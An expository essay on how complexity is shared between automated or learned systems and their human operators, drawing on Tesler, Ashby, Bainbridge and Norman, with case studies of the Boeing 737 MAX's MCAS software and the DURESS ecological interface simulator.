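# How complexity should be divided between a learned system and its human operator

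## The principle and the difficulty it leaves

To start an early motor car, a driver held out a choke wire while turning a crank, spun the crank hard, then ran round to advance the spark, reduce the fuel and switch to the magneto. Donald Norman, a cognitive scientist who writes about design, quotes John Steinbeck's description of this routine in *Complexity again*, a column for InteriorMotives. Today the driver presses a button. The engine still needs the right mixture of fuel and air and a spark at the right moment, but the car's electronics now control both, so the work has moved from the person to the machine. As a result, the driver no longer learns how the work is done, though this matters little unless the engine fails to start.

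Engineers who study such transfers distinguish a system's internal complexity (how many interacting parts, states and rules it has) from its perceived complexity (how complicated it seems to the person using it). A modern car has far more internal complexity than an old one, but starting it feels far simpler. A motorist with a dead engine can call a mechanic, but an operator, the person who supervises a running system and can step in, often can't wait for help, because the system may be an aircraft in flight or a chemical plant under pressure. The principle is therefore that designers should decide which part of a task's complexity the machine will handle, and give the operator the information, controls and practice needed to handle the rest.

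### Where the principle comes from

The principle has no single founding text, but its best-known statement comes from software. Larry Tesler, a computer scientist at Xerox PARC and later at Apple, formulated a law of conservation of complexity in about 1984. On his page *The Law of Conservation of Complexity*, he writes that every application has "an inherent amount of irreducible complexity", and that the only question is whether the user, the application developer or the platform developer will deal with it. *Tesler's law*, on the design site Laws of UX, traces the idea to his work on shared software libraries, where one team's effort could spare both users and other programmers work. Tesler wanted engineers to take on the burden. If a million users each lose a minute a day, together they lose more than 16,000 hours a day, while an engineer might need perhaps 40 hours to fix the cause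 once.

Tesler's page also lists later formulations, two of which he marks as independent of his own. Tognazzini (1998), in *The Complexity Paradox*, put the law more bluntly, saying that one can only shift the burden. That is too strong if it covers all complexity. The limousine driver in Norman's column had given up trying to set the clock in a car he had owned for a year, and a clock need not be that hard to set. If the law holds at all, it holds for the complexity that remains after good design has removed the needless part, and nobody has a way to measure what remains. The law also concerns users of working software and does not address what happens when the software fails and someone must do its job.

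An older and more exact statement is the law of requisite variety, which W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and one of the founders of cybernetics, set out in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). "Variety" here means the number of distinguishable states. If each disturbance to a system needs a different response, a controller can keep the system on course only if it has at least as many responses as there are disturbances and the information to choose among them.

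Suppose a plant can develop 12 faults, each of which needs a different response, and the control panel has a single display with 3 states. An operator with no other information can tell apart only 3 groups of faults, averaging 4 each, and can choose only one response per group, so at most 3 of the 12 faults will get the right one. If all 12 are equally likely, even the most skilled operator will succeed in at most a quarter of cases. To raise that limit, the designers can add a second display with 4 states that splits each group into single faults, since 3 × 4 = 12. They can build a machine that handles 9 of the faults and leaves 3 for the operator. Or they can find one response, such as a safe shutdown, that works for a whole group.

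When faults interact, the operator may have to handle more situations than there are faults. If any two of the 12 faults can occur together and each pair needs its own treatment, the operator faces another 66 situations.

The third statement comes from Boy and Bradshaw (2006), who hold in *Perceived complexity versus internal complexity* that a system's internal complexity must be available to its operator when the system is "not entirely mastered, robust and reliable". Once the system is reliable and robust enough for routine use, they say, seeing the internal complexity no longer helps the operator, and it should be hidden. They compare this to a magician, who has no reason to show the strings while the trick works. When the operator does need to see inside, they ask whether the displayed outputs are enough to work out what the system is doing, and whether the available inputs are enough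 to influence it. They add that the operator of a highly automated system needs to know why it is doing what it does, as well as its current state. From here on, "observability" means something close to this: how far the operator can tell from the interface what the system is doing, why, and what it will do next.

Boy and Bradshaw argue from concepts and from experience in aviation. They report no experiment and give no threshold for "reliable". They also concede that nobody can even estimate the probability of the most serious failures. This damages the rule, because a designer who may hide the workings only of a reliable system may have no way to judge its reliability for the failures that matter most.

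### What automation does to the person who watches

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, described what happens to the operator when designers give the matter little thought. Her paper *Ironies of Automation* (1983) is mainly about process plants, with some examples from flight decks. She used "irony" to mean a result directly opposite to the one expected, which Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, interpret as a solution that makes the problem bigger. The designer she describes regards people as unreliable and automates whatever can be automated. The operator is left with the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate, which may not form a sensible job. These tasks are usually monitoring the automatic system and taking over when it goes wrong.

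An operator who takes over from an automated system needs skills that monitoring does not exercise. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level with a few well-judged actions, while a novice makes it swing above and below the target. Bainbridge argued that an experienced operator who has only monitored for a long time may have become a novice again. Knowledge of the plant also fades, because people retrieve well what they use often. She also reported a concern that automated plants at the time depended on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation would never acquire. The operator also needs to know the plant's current state. Manual operators sometimes came in fifteen to thirty minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator summoned by an alarm has no time to do this and must control a process that is already behaving abnormally.

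Monitoring may be worse, although it sounds easier. Bainbridge cited vigilance studies in which even highly motivated people could not maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happened. Requiring the operator to write down readings does not solve this, since people can write numbers without noticing what they are. A deeper objection is that a company installs the computer because it makes certain decisions faster and better than a person, then asks a person to check those decisions as they happen. If human judgement was not good enough to make a decision, it is unclear what the person should check it against.

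Bainbridge's main claim was that people who only watch automation lose awareness and skill, and become slow or unable to take over. She drew on other people's studies and on plant experience, and ran no experiment for the paper. Researchers have since named her claim the out-of-the-loop problem. Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris tested it in 1995 with a navigation task automated by an expert system, a program that applies rules its designers wrote. They varied how much control participants kept, made the system fail, and measured how long participants then took to decide for themselves. Participants with poor situation awareness (a grasp of what was going on) were slower after the failure, and those who had kept more control lost less awareness. They thought the most likely cause was that participants had shifted from actively to passively processing information. If so, a better display is only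 part of a remedy, since a person with no reason to work with the information may look at it and take in little. Endsley and Kiris measured the effect in one task, so their results do not give a rate for cockpits or control rooms.

Automation bias is a related failing, in which a person follows an automated suggestion even when other evidence contradicts it. In one experiment, researchers gave pilots a false automated alert telling them to shut off an engine. Every pilot did so, though the same pilots insisted in interviews that they would only have reduced it to idle. Automation bias and a poor display both contributed to the grounding of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*. Lee and Seppelt recount in *Human Factors in Automation Design* that the ship lost its satellite positioning signal and the navigation system fell back on estimating position from speed and heading. For more than 24 hours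 the crew followed an electronic chart that showed the ship on its intended course while it drifted many miles away. They did not act on the warning signs, which included other boats, lights on the shore and the changing colour of the water.

### Lists, levels and why tasks do not swap cleanly

The obvious way to divide a job between a person and a machine is to give each part to whichever does it better. In 1951 a committee of the US National Research Council drew up a list for this purpose, now known as Fitts's list, while preparing for a national air traffic control system. *Man versus Machine or Man + Machine?* (Cummings, 2014) reproduces the list, in which machines are superior in speed, power, consistency and literal memory, and people are superior in judgement, reasoning from particular cases and coping with variation.

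Engineers later added a scale, called levels of automation, for how much of a decision the computer takes over. In the ten-level version, the person does everything at level 1. At level 5, the computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves. At level 6, it gives the person a limited time to veto the action, and at level 7, it acts and then informs the person. At level 10, it acts without regard to the person. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) studied the intermediate levels in a simulated control task, as a way to keep operators involved in work that full automation would take from them.

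The objection to both tools is that they assume a task can be moved from a person to a machine without changing anything else. David Woods, a founder of cognitive systems engineering, calls this assumption a myth of substitution. Lee and Seppelt give the example of the examination that the US Coast Guard used to certify radar operators, in which 75% of the items tested skills that the new radar had automated. The new radar also let one person track many more ships, which made knowing the rules of navigation more important, but the examination gave those rules too little weight. Automation can also reduce work at the wrong time. A flight management system reduces pilots' work in straight and level flight, when they have little to do, and adds programming work as they prepare to land, when they are already busy.

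Cummings accepts much of this criticism but defends the scale because it gave engineers without training in human factors a vocabulary for discussing competing designs. She proposes dividing work by uncertainty, so that the machine handles routine control with reliable sensors, people handle judgement under conditions nobody foresaw, and the two collaborate across a wide middle ground. She cites the airliner that landed in the Hudson River in 2009 after its engines failed. The captain chose the river over the nearby airports, while the flight control system trimmed the plane and computed the ideal glide speed, which pilots find hard to hold. The landing is an unusually clear example of shared complexity, but it worked because the captain had the experience to make his part of the decision.

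### The rival answers

Many engineers would let the machine handle as much complexity as it can, and for some failures there is no alternative. Bainbridge herself wrote that when a failure develops within seconds, as it can in a pressurised-water nuclear reactor, the response must be automatic whatever the expense, and that if nobody can make it reliable enough, the plant should not be built. The record in ordinary operation is also good. Norman, mostly a critic of how designers practise automation, acknowledged that accident rates for modern aircraft had fallen as automation spread. Counts of accidents that involved automation leave out the accidents it prevented. But giving the machine as much as it can handle still leaves someone to deal with the rest.

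Norman (1989) argues in *The "Problem" of Automation*, which the Royal Society published in 1990, that the fault lies in missing feedback rather than in automation itself. His own answer is to show the operator more. In 1985 the outer right engine of a China Airlines 747 slowly lost power. The autopilot compensated for the uneven thrust until it reached its limit, and by then the crew had no time to find the cause. The aircraft fell 31,500 feet before they recovered it. Norman asks the reader to imagine a human first officer flying the same aircraft by hand. As the correction grew, the first officer would probably have mentioned it, and the captain would have started looking for the cause. Norman also cites a 1979 crash to show that the problem can occur without automation. The captain was incapacitated, perhaps already dead, and the first officer failed to notice because this captain rarely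 answered anyway.

In Norman's account, the autopilot moved the same control wheel the pilots used, so the information was in front of the crew, but they did not attend to it. This complicates his remedy, because putting more information on the panel will not solve the problem, and an alarm for every instrument makes it worse. Norman wanted continual feedback of the kind colleagues give each other in passing, and he admitted that nobody yet knew how to build it.

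Woods made a similar argument in a 1996 chapter whose title contrasts "apparent simplicity" with "real complexity". Woods (2015), in *Releasing the Adaptive Power of Human Systems*, presents the contrast in a table. Developers expect a new system to offload work and focus attention on the right answer, but operators find that it creates new kinds of mental work, often at bad moments, and gives them more activity to track. He also lists questions that practitioners ask about automation, including what it is doing, why, what it will do next and how it got into its present mode. The *Royal Majesty*'s chart had the kind of simplicity Woods distrusts, because it showed the ship's position neatly but gave the crew no sign that the underlying data was now of a different kind. Advocates of display need not show the operator every internal state, however. In *Simplicity Is Not the Answer*, a column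 for ACM Interactions, Norman says the goal is an understandable system, one that gives its user a coherent idea of what is happening and what to expect.

Boy and Bradshaw's rule, which falls between these positions, is to hide the workings of what is reliable and show the rest. It explains why both sides can produce convincing examples. Its weakness is that the operator of a reliable system will still, on rare occasions, need what the designer has hidden.

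The remaining answer is to make the machine itself simpler. Bainbridge reasoned that if a person must check the details of a computer's decisions, the computer has to use methods and work at a rate that the person can follow, "even when this may not be the most efficient method technically". For learned systems the equivalent is an interpretable model, one whose calculation a person can read directly. Norman would also have allowed simplification. He thought the automation of his day was intelligent enough to take over routine work but not to handle every abnormality or report on itself, and that designers should make it either less intelligent or more so. A simpler machine may perform worse, and how much worse depends on the task.

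### Reliability against readiness

Boy and Bradshaw's rule and Bainbridge's ironies together present a difficulty. The more reliable a system is, the stronger the case for hiding its workings, but the less prepared its operator is for the rare failure. Bainbridge recognized this in 1983, remarking that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need manual intervention, may need the greatest investment in operator training. Endsley (2023), in *Ironies of artificial intelligence*, calls this the automation conundrum: as automation grows in scope and reliability, the people overseeing it become less likely to notice critical information and be able to take over.

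How much this matters depends on how often the system fails and what share of those failures the operator mishandles, and the share rises as failures become rarer. In an invented example, an operator works 1,500 hours a year with a system that fails often enough to keep them in practice, and they mishandle only 5% of failures. With a more reliable system, they lose that practice and mishandle 80%.

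| Hours between failures | Failures in a working year | Share the operator mishandles | Hours between mishandled failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 10 | 5% | 3,000 |
| 1,500 | 1 | 80% | 1,875 |
| 15,000 | 0.1 | 80% | 18,750 |
| 15,000 | 0.1 | 20% | 75,000 |

A tenfold gain in reliability has made things worse, because the operator deteriorated faster than the machine improved. Norman had this region in mind when he later wrote that automation is most dangerous when it is mostly there. A hundredfold gain more than offsets the same deterioration, so the conundrum is not a general argument against reliable automation. But as the last row shows, there may still be a large benefit even at high reliability if a better display or regular practice can bring the mishandled share back down. Whether either can is an empirical question, and the figures above are not evidence about any real system.

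### What changes with a learned system

Most of the systems these writers considered followed rules that people wrote, whereas a learned system gets its behaviour from training on data. Endsley argues that the old problems carry over unchanged to learned systems, because how a machine came by its behaviour makes no difference to a person watching it. Two things do change, however, when the system is learned.

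One difficulty is that designers cannot simply display a learned system's rules. The rules of an older autopilot could be very hard for a pilot to grasp, but an engineer could look them up, and Norman could specify that the 747's crew should have seen the growing correction. A learned system contains numbers that training has adjusted, and no rules that anyone wrote down. Endsley notes that even the developers are often unaware which features of a situation the system is using. Designers can still display its inputs, its output, a measure of confidence or an explanation produced by some further method, but they have to find out by experiment whether these help. Operators form their picture of the system from experience with it, often wrongly, and retraining can make even a correct picture out of date.

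The other change concerns reliability, on which Boy and Bradshaw's rule depends. Engineers can reason from a system's written rules to cases they have not tested, but with a learned system they have to rely mostly on tests. If a system passes *n* independent trials without a failure, the highest failure rate *p* compatible with this result at 95% confidence satisfies (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* of roughly 3/*n*. Three thousand clean trials therefore rule out a failure rate above about 1 in 1,000, and ruling out one above 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000. This calculation assumes that the trials resemble the situations the system will meet in use, and so does a designer who hides a learned system's workings because it has proved reliable. Endsley counts any use outside the conditions of training as a form of bias, and expects the system to do worse there. An operator is also most likely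 to have to step in during such use.

Eight cases put the principle to the test: an aircraft, a plant display, automated cars, hospital alerts, explanations of a model's predictions, coding agents, AI systems that watch other AI systems, and a law. The aircraft and the plant display involve no learned system, and belong here because engineers worked out the principle on machines of that kind. The same four questions apply to each case:

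1. What did the machine do alone?
2. What did the operator have to know and do?
3. What did the interface show, and what did it leave out?
4. Where did later changes move the complexity?

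## The Boeing 737 MAX: automation its pilots were not told about

The Boeing 737 MAX is a passenger jet that entered service in May 2017. Two crashed, Lion Air flight 610 off Indonesia on 29 October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 on 10 March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. On both flights, a faulty sensor caused flight control software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to repeatedly push the nose down. MCAS was conventional software, not a learned system, but the case shows complexity hidden from the operator, because the Lion Air pilots had to deal with the failure of a function they did not know existed.

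### What MCAS did

Boeing designed the MAX to feel like the previous model, the 737 NG, to fly. But the MAX's larger engines, mounted higher and farther forward, made the control column feel lighter than the regulations allow in a few unusual situations, such as the approach to a stall. Boeing chose to correct this with software, according to the US Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) *Summary of the FAA's Review of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020).

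MCAS acted on the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. Pilots adjust its angle, or trim it, so that they do not have to keep pushing or pulling on the column. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents for the US government. Its description in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), combined with the FAA's, gives this sequence for the original version:

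1. With the autopilot off and the flaps fully retracted, the software read the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air, from a single sensor on one side of the fuselage.
2. If the reading passed a threshold that varied with airspeed, the software moved the stabiliser to lower the nose, at 0.27 degrees per second and by up to 2.5 degrees.
3. When the reading fell below the threshold, the software moved the stabiliser back.
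4. If a pilot pressed the electric trim switches on the control wheel, the movement stopped and the pilot could reverse it. Releasing the switches reset the function, and if the reading was still high, the nose-down movement began again five seconds later.

When the sensor worked, the sequence ended by itself because lowering the nose reduces the angle of attack. If the sensor was stuck at a high reading, the sequence did not stop by itself, and a pilot who corrected the trim in the ordinary way also rearmed the function. A full command took just over nine seconds at the stated rate. Each command moved the stabiliser by a set amount, whatever its current position, so repeated movements could add up. In a hypothetical case, a pilot who removed 1.5 of every 2.5 degrees would be 5 degrees out of trim after five commands. The FAA found that repeated commands moved the stabiliser so far out of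 position that crews could not compensate with the control column alone.

Pilots could stop MCAS for good with two cutout switches on the centre console, which disconnected the electric motor and left them to turn the stabiliser by hand with a wheel. Extending the flaps also stopped it, but pulling back on the column did not. Barshi, Degani and colleagues, in *Analyses of the Boeing 737MAX Accidents*, trace this to a switch under the cockpit floor that cuts off the trim motor when a pilot moves the column against it. MCAS had to work while the pilot was pulling back, so the design disabled that switch whenever MCAS was active. Pulling back would therefore stop a failing autopilot from lowering the nose, but not MCAS. A pilot who could not tell which of the two was lowering the nose could not predict whether pulling back would stop it, although an engineer with the design documents could have.

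### What the pilots had to go on

The manuals and training did not prepare pilots for any of this. Indonesia's accident investigators found in KNKT's *Final Report B38M (PK-LQP) en route northeast of Jakarta Indonesia* (2019) that MCAS had not been disclosed and that the faulty sensor was its only source of data. Democratic staff of the US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found in *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) that Boeing had rejected an indicator light for MCAS, and that references to the function had disappeared from the pilots' material. They also found that Boeing had designed the MAX with the objective that pilots moving from the NG would need only "Level B" training, which doesn't require a flight simulator. A new function that needed simulator practice would have put that objective at risk.

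The aircraft had an alert, AOA DISAGREE, that was meant to come on when the left and right angle-of-attack sensors differed by more than 10 degrees for more than 10 seconds. Boeing had intended it to be standard, but the display software tied it to an optional gauge, so it worked only for airlines that had chosen the gauge. The sensors differed by about 20 degrees on the Lion Air flight and 59 on the Ethiopian one.

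Even with a working alert, a pilot who had never heard of MCAS would not have known why the stabiliser was moving. The alert might have helped the engineers on the ground, however, by directing them to the sensors.

Meanwhile, the bad reading set off several other warnings. The captain's stick shaker, which vibrates the column when the aircraft is close to a stall, activated on both accident flights. Alerts showed that the captain's and first officer's airspeed and altitude readings disagreed, but not which side was right. The 737 keeps the instruments on the two sides largely separate and, as Barshi and colleagues point out, the crew must work out which set has failed. None of the warnings identified the sensor or MCAS. The pilots could see the trim wheel turning, but that was ambiguous too, because an older function, speed trim, also moves the stabiliser automatically in ordinary manual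 flight.

### What the crews could infer

On the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight, a different crew had the same failure and landed safely. After several nose-down movements, they noticed that the aircraft was trimming itself. The captain used the cutout switches to turn off the electric trim motor, turned it back on, saw the problem return almost at once, and turned it off again. This showed him that something was wrongly driving the electric trim, and he could stop it without knowing the cause. After landing, he told an engineer about the airspeed and altitude alerts and a warning light for the system that gives the control column its feel. According to KNKT, the written defect entry was incomplete and the fault remained.

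The next crew's trouble began at takeoff, before MCAS could act. The stick shaker started, which could mean that the aircraft was about to stall or that the warning was false, and a false warning became more likely as they kept climbing. The speed and altitude alerts then suggested a fault on one side. Nothing had yet indicated a problem with the stabiliser when the captain asked for the unreliable airspeed checklist, which the first officer had trouble finding.

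Then the crew retracted the flaps, which armed MCAS, and the nose went down for ten seconds. The captain trimmed it back up and had the flaps extended again, and the automatic movements stopped for almost two minutes. This was a good clue only for someone who knew of a function that depended on the flaps. After the flaps came up again, MCAS lowered the nose more than 20 times in six minutes. The captain countered the movements with his thumb switch without mentioning it. Barshi and colleagues infer from a transcript and the recorded data that he may not have been fully aware of doing so. When he handed over control, the first officer did not trim enough and the aircraft dived into the sea.

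The Ethiopian crew had more information. On 7 November 2018, the FAA had issued an emergency directive in which it described the effects of a false angle-of-attack reading and instructed pilots to move the cutout switches to CUTOUT and leave them there. According to the NTSB's summary of the preliminary report, the captain partly countered the first nose-down movement and fully countered the second, but the aircraft was still out of trim. The pilots discussed the cutout switches and then apparently used them.

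This was the right inference, but the pilots still had to pull on the column to stay level, and they could correct the trim only with the hand wheel. About half a minute before impact, the electric trim briefly worked again, which suggests that the switches were no longer at cutout. Five seconds later, MCAS lowered the nose again. Knowing about MCAS and how to disable it had not been enough, because by then the crew's task had become physically harder.

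### The assumption about pilots

Boeing's safety assessment considered the possibility that MCAS would move the stabiliser when it should not. Following FAA guidance, Boeing assumed that pilots would readily recognise the movement, counter it with the normal controls without exceptional skill, and follow the memorised procedure for a runaway stabiliser if necessary. It also assumed that they would act immediately to relieve the force on the column. Based on these assumptions, which it used for all its models, Boeing classed the hazard in normal flight as "major", which is less severe than "hazardous" or "catastrophic" and has less demanding design requirements.

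Boeing tested the failure with pilots in a simulator, but the test moved the stabiliser as MCAS would have without simulating the cause. The pilots felt the heavier column and saw the trim wheel turn and the nose drop, but they did not also have to deal with a stick shaker or disagreeing instruments. The House committee describes a test scenario in which a ten-second response by a Boeing test pilot was "catastrophic".

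The NTSB concluded in September 2019 that Boeing's assumptions had not adequately accounted for how multiple alerts would affect pilots' responses. It found that the crews of both accident flights and of the earlier Lion Air flight had all responded differently, and that none had responded as Boeing assumed. Boeing had therefore tested an easier failure than the one the crews faced. The NTSB recommended that Boeing and other manufacturers consider every alert a failure could produce before assuming that pilots would respond correctly. The report did not analyse the pilots' actions, as NTSB chairman Robert Sumwalt stressed in the agency's announcement, so it does not settle whether better-trained crews would have coped.

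### The case for leaving MCAS out

There was a respectable argument for not telling pilots about MCAS. It was meant to make the MAX feel like an aircraft they already knew, it operated in parts of the flight range that airliners rarely enter, and it needed no command from the pilot. If it failed, the stabiliser would move when it should not, and pilots already had a procedure for that. According to the aviation magazine Flying, Boeing omitted specific training because it expected pilots to recognise an MCAS fault as familiar runaway trim. On this view, pilots need to know what to do, and explaining another cause of the same problem would only take up limited training time. Boy and Bradshaw's rule would also support hiding the function, provided it was reliable.

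The previous Lion Air flight is the best evidence for the argument. The FAA concluded from it that an average crew "with no prior awareness" could sort out the failure using existing procedures. But one crew's success doesn't show that an average crew would succeed, and that crew did so only after several activations and a risky trial with the switches. The FAA itself ordered urgent action within days of reviewing the data.

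The claim that the failure would look familiar is even weaker. Boeing's analysis had described a continuous nose-down movement, but MCAS stopped whenever the pilot trimmed and resumed five seconds later. The FAA later approved a revised runaway stabiliser checklist whose opening condition covered movement that was continuous "or in a manner not appropriate for flight conditions", which suggests that the old wording did not clearly fit MCAS.

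More fundamentally, Boeing's argument was close to circular. Boeing could treat MCAS as a moderate hazard, with only one sensor feeding it, because pilots would correct its errors. It could leave MCAS out of their training because they would supposedly recognise those errors anyway. Both decisions relied on the same pilot response, which had not been tested. The Ethiopian accident suggests that a paragraph in the manual would not have been enough to prevent both crashes. An explanation might have helped the Lion Air crew understand the effect of the flaps, but it would not have stopped one false reading from producing repeated commands.

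### Pilots had been surprised before

Boeing had ample warning that pilots can misread automation. In *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, Woods and Sarter (1998) drew on their cockpit studies, along with surveys, incident reports and conversations with pilots and instructors. They used "automation surprise" to describe when automation does something the crew did not expect, or fails to do something they expected. The risk was greatest under three conditions, all of which MCAS met: the system acted without an instruction immediately beforehand, the crew did not fully understand how it worked, and feedback about its present and future behaviour was weak.

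They also found that crews generally noticed such a misunderstanding when the aircraft did something odd, such as flying through the altitude at which it should have levelled off, rather than from their displays. By then there might be little time to recover. In most of these cases, the pilots at least knew the automation existed and could ask how it had got into its present mode. The Lion Air crew could not ask this about MCAS because they did not know it existed. The MAX's familiar feel was an example of what Woods had called apparent simplicity.

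Woods and Sarter argued that such designs survive because pilots' skill usually makes up for them. Most breakdowns are harmless, so a good record may reflect the crews more than the design. The Lion Air flight that landed safely fits this pattern closely. Woods and Sarter also reported heavy commercial pressure to shorten training and a belief that buying more automation would reduce the need for human expertise. Their data showed that more automation instead created new things to know. Training managers told them, however, that the systems already took more time to teach than was available, which helps Boeing's side. Their paper gives no rate at which surprises lead to accidents, but it identified the danger almost two decades before the MAX entered service.

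### What changed before the aircraft flew again

The FAA grounded the MAX on 13 March 2019 and lifted the order on 18 November 2020. The main changes moved complexity as follows:

| Change | Where the complexity went |
|---|---|
| MCAS compares both sensors and shuts down for the rest of the flight if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees for a set time | Machine |
| MCAS activates only once for each high reading, and using the trim switches no longer resets it | Machine |
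| A limit on total stabiliser movement leaves pilots able to control the aircraft with the column alone | Machine |
| Each flight control computer checks the other's trim commands and can block a wrong one | Machine |
| Boeing separated wiring that could have caused a stabiliser fault | Machine |
| AOA DISAGREE works on every aircraft, with or without the optional gauge | Display |
| The SPEED TRIM FAIL light shows when MCAS has shut down | Display |
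| Eight new or revised procedures cover trim, airspeed and sensor faults | Training |
| Pilots must complete special training on the MAX | Training |

Other changes concerned maintenance. The sensor on the Lion Air aircraft had been miscalibrated during an earlier repair, so the FAA required airlines to test the sensors on every aircraft before it flew again, and an independent final check was added to the repair instructions. These changes moved some of the complexity to maintenance engineers, whose work pilots do not see.

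The software changes did the most to remove the original danger. The FAA wanted safe flight not to depend on how quickly a crew carried out a procedure. MCAS now stops if the sensors disagree, and the crew gets a light that calls for no action. However, if the electronics detect that a sensor's circuit has failed, MCAS continues to use the other sensor alone, though a second fault could then produce only a single limited command. The added checks also caused a stabiliser warning light to come on during test flights, because the two computers were working from slightly different data, and Boeing had to revise the software again.

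The display changes did less. The AOA DISAGREE alert shows that the sensors conflict and leads the crew to the checklist for unreliable airspeed. They must still work out which instruments to trust, but Boeing simplified the checklist so that they can do this without looking up tables of pitch and power. The Ethiopian crew had difficulty turning the hand wheel, and the runaway stabiliser checklist now includes a note that slowing down makes it easier to turn.

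The Congressional Research Service's *Boeing 737 Max to Fly Again, Clouded by Certification Concerns* (2020) notes that the FAA's order included simulator sessions on responding to MCAS failures. This training reversed Boeing's earlier position. Boeing had already promised, in its statement on the Indonesian report, new manuals and training to give every pilot "all of the information they need".

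This time, Boeing and the FAA also tested the failures with their accompanying alerts. Four airline crews each flew at least four of seven realistic simulator scenarios, which included a sensor reading 40 degrees too high. Even 16 perfect runs, counted as independent trials of one task, could not rule out a failure rate of about 17% at 95% confidence, so they would be poor support for a design that relied on pilots responding quickly and correctly. The FAA concluded from its broader analysis and simulator testing that no failure of the revised speed trim system, which includes MCAS, requires immediate action or exceptional skill from the pilots.

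## The DURESS simulator: a display that shows how a plant works

At four in the morning on 28 March 1979, pumps that fed water to the steam generators stopped at unit 2 of Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Pressure rose in the reactor's cooling system, a relief valve opened to let steam out, and the reactor shut down, all as designed. The valve should have closed 13 seconds into the accident, but it stuck open, and water escaped for more than two hours. The operators concluded that the valve had shut because a light on the control panel had gone out. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found later that year that the light showed only that the control system had sent the signal to close the valve.

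Some readings pointed to a leak, including the temperature of the drain pipe below the valve. But more than 100 alarms went off early in the accident, some key indicators were on the back of the panel, and the printer that logged the alarms fell more than an hour behind. Other instruments gave what the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) calls inadequate or misleading information. The operators relied on the water level in the pressuriser, a tank that controls the pressure of the cooling system. The level was rising because steam forming in the reactor was pushing water into the tank. The operators had been trained to keep the tank from filling up, so they cut the emergency water supply from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. Over the first 100 minutes, the system lost about 320 gallons a minute. The commission concluded that the core would not have been damaged, even with the valve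 stuck open, if the operators had left the supply alone.

Operators at Davis-Besse, a plant with a reactor from the same manufacturer, had made much the same mistake in September 1977. A relief valve stuck open, the level rose while the pressure fell, and they interfered with the emergency supply. There were no serious consequences because the plant was running at only 9% power and the operators closed a backup valve after about 20 minutes. The manufacturer and the NRC both investigated, but neither told other plants what operators should do. This history makes it hard to blame the later accident on one unusually poor crew.

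In *Clarification of TMI Action Plan Requirements* (1980), the NRC required plants to show the actual position of relief valves and how far the coolant was from boiling. The valve requirement corrected a single light. The margin to boiling is more general information. No single sensor measures it, so a computer calculates it from pressure and temperature, and it is useful whichever valve has failed. Ecological interface design tries to build a whole display from this kind of information.

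### Drawing the limits of the process

Two engineers, Jens Rasmussen of Denmark's Risø National Laboratory and the younger Kim Vicente, developed ecological interface design in the late 1980s and early 1990s. The word "ecological" comes from the psychologist James Gibson, who studied how people steer by what they see around them. A driver can see the gap ahead and how fast it is closing, and can sense where the car can safely go without having to calculate it. According to *Ecological Interface Design for Vehicle Locomotion Control* (van Paassen, Borst and colleagues, 2018), control rooms typically contained all the necessary data but arranged it in a way that hid the relations that mattered for control. Rasmussen and Vicente wanted to draw those relations, so that an operator could see the limits of a process much as a driver sees the edge of the road.

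The designer describes the plant before the operator's tasks, because a list of tasks covers only the events that somebody foresaw, while the laws governing water and energy also hold in unexpected events. Rasmussen's abstraction hierarchy describes a plant at five levels, from its purpose down to its physical parts. Vicente applied it to DURESS (DUal REservoir System Simulation), a small simulated plant in which two pumps feed two reservoirs through a set of valves. Each reservoir has a heater and an outlet valve.

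| Level | What it covers in DURESS |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Supplying enough water from each reservoir at the right temperature |
| Balances | Mass and energy entering, leaving and stored |
| General functions | Moving, storing and heating water |
| Components | The settings of the pumps, valves and heaters |
| Physical form | Where the parts are and what they look like |

Moving down the table shows how the plant achieves something, and moving up shows what a part is for. An operator who sees that a reservoir is losing energy can look down to the heater and the inlet valves for a cause, then up to see which supply is at risk.

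Vicente compared two displays. The first showed the components and the levels and temperatures the operator had to manage, and the second added the mass and energy balances. For each reservoir, it showed one bar for the water flowing in, another below it for the water flowing out, and a line joining their ends. The line is vertical when the bars are equal and the level should hold steady, and it slopes when the inflow is larger and the level should rise. In terms of Ashby's law, the second display has more distinguishable states, so an operator can tell apart faults that look alike on the first.

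The plant had no automatic controller, so the operator set every valve, pump and heater. The only extra work the computer did for the second display was to calculate and draw the balances.

### A leak that no component shows

In a made-up example, a reservoir holds 60 litres of water at 40 °C. Each minute, 10 litres at 10 °C flow in and 8 litres flow out, and the heater supplies just enough heat to warm the incoming water to 40 °C. The reservoir should gain 2 litres a minute. Then it cracks and leaks 3 litres a minute, so it loses 1 litre a minute instead.

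On the component display, nothing looks wrong. The pump is running, the valves are where the operator put them, the temperature is 40 °C, and 59 litres is as ordinary an amount as 60. If a low-level alarm is set at 30 litres, it will sound half an hour later. On the second display, the bars call for a rising level while the actual level falls, and the size of the disagreement is the size of the leak:

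unexplained loss = inflow − outflow − rate of level change = 10 − 8 − (−1) = 3 litres a minute.

An operator with only the first display would have to think of this calculation before doing it.

The obvious objection is that a sensor may have failed. The balance shows that the readings conflict, but not which of them is wrong, and at least four faults would produce exactly the same picture. The operator can separate some of them by watching the temperature and by closing the outlet valve for a moment:

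| Fault | Temperature | Indicated level after closing the outlet |
|---|---|---|
| Tank leaks 3 litres a minute | Steady | Rises by 7 litres a minute |
| Inflow meter reads 3 too high | Rises by 1.5 °C a minute | Rises by 7 litres a minute |
| Outflow meter reads 3 too low | Steady | Rises by 10 litres a minute |
| Level gauge drifts down by 3 litres a minute | Steady | Rises by 7 litres a minute |

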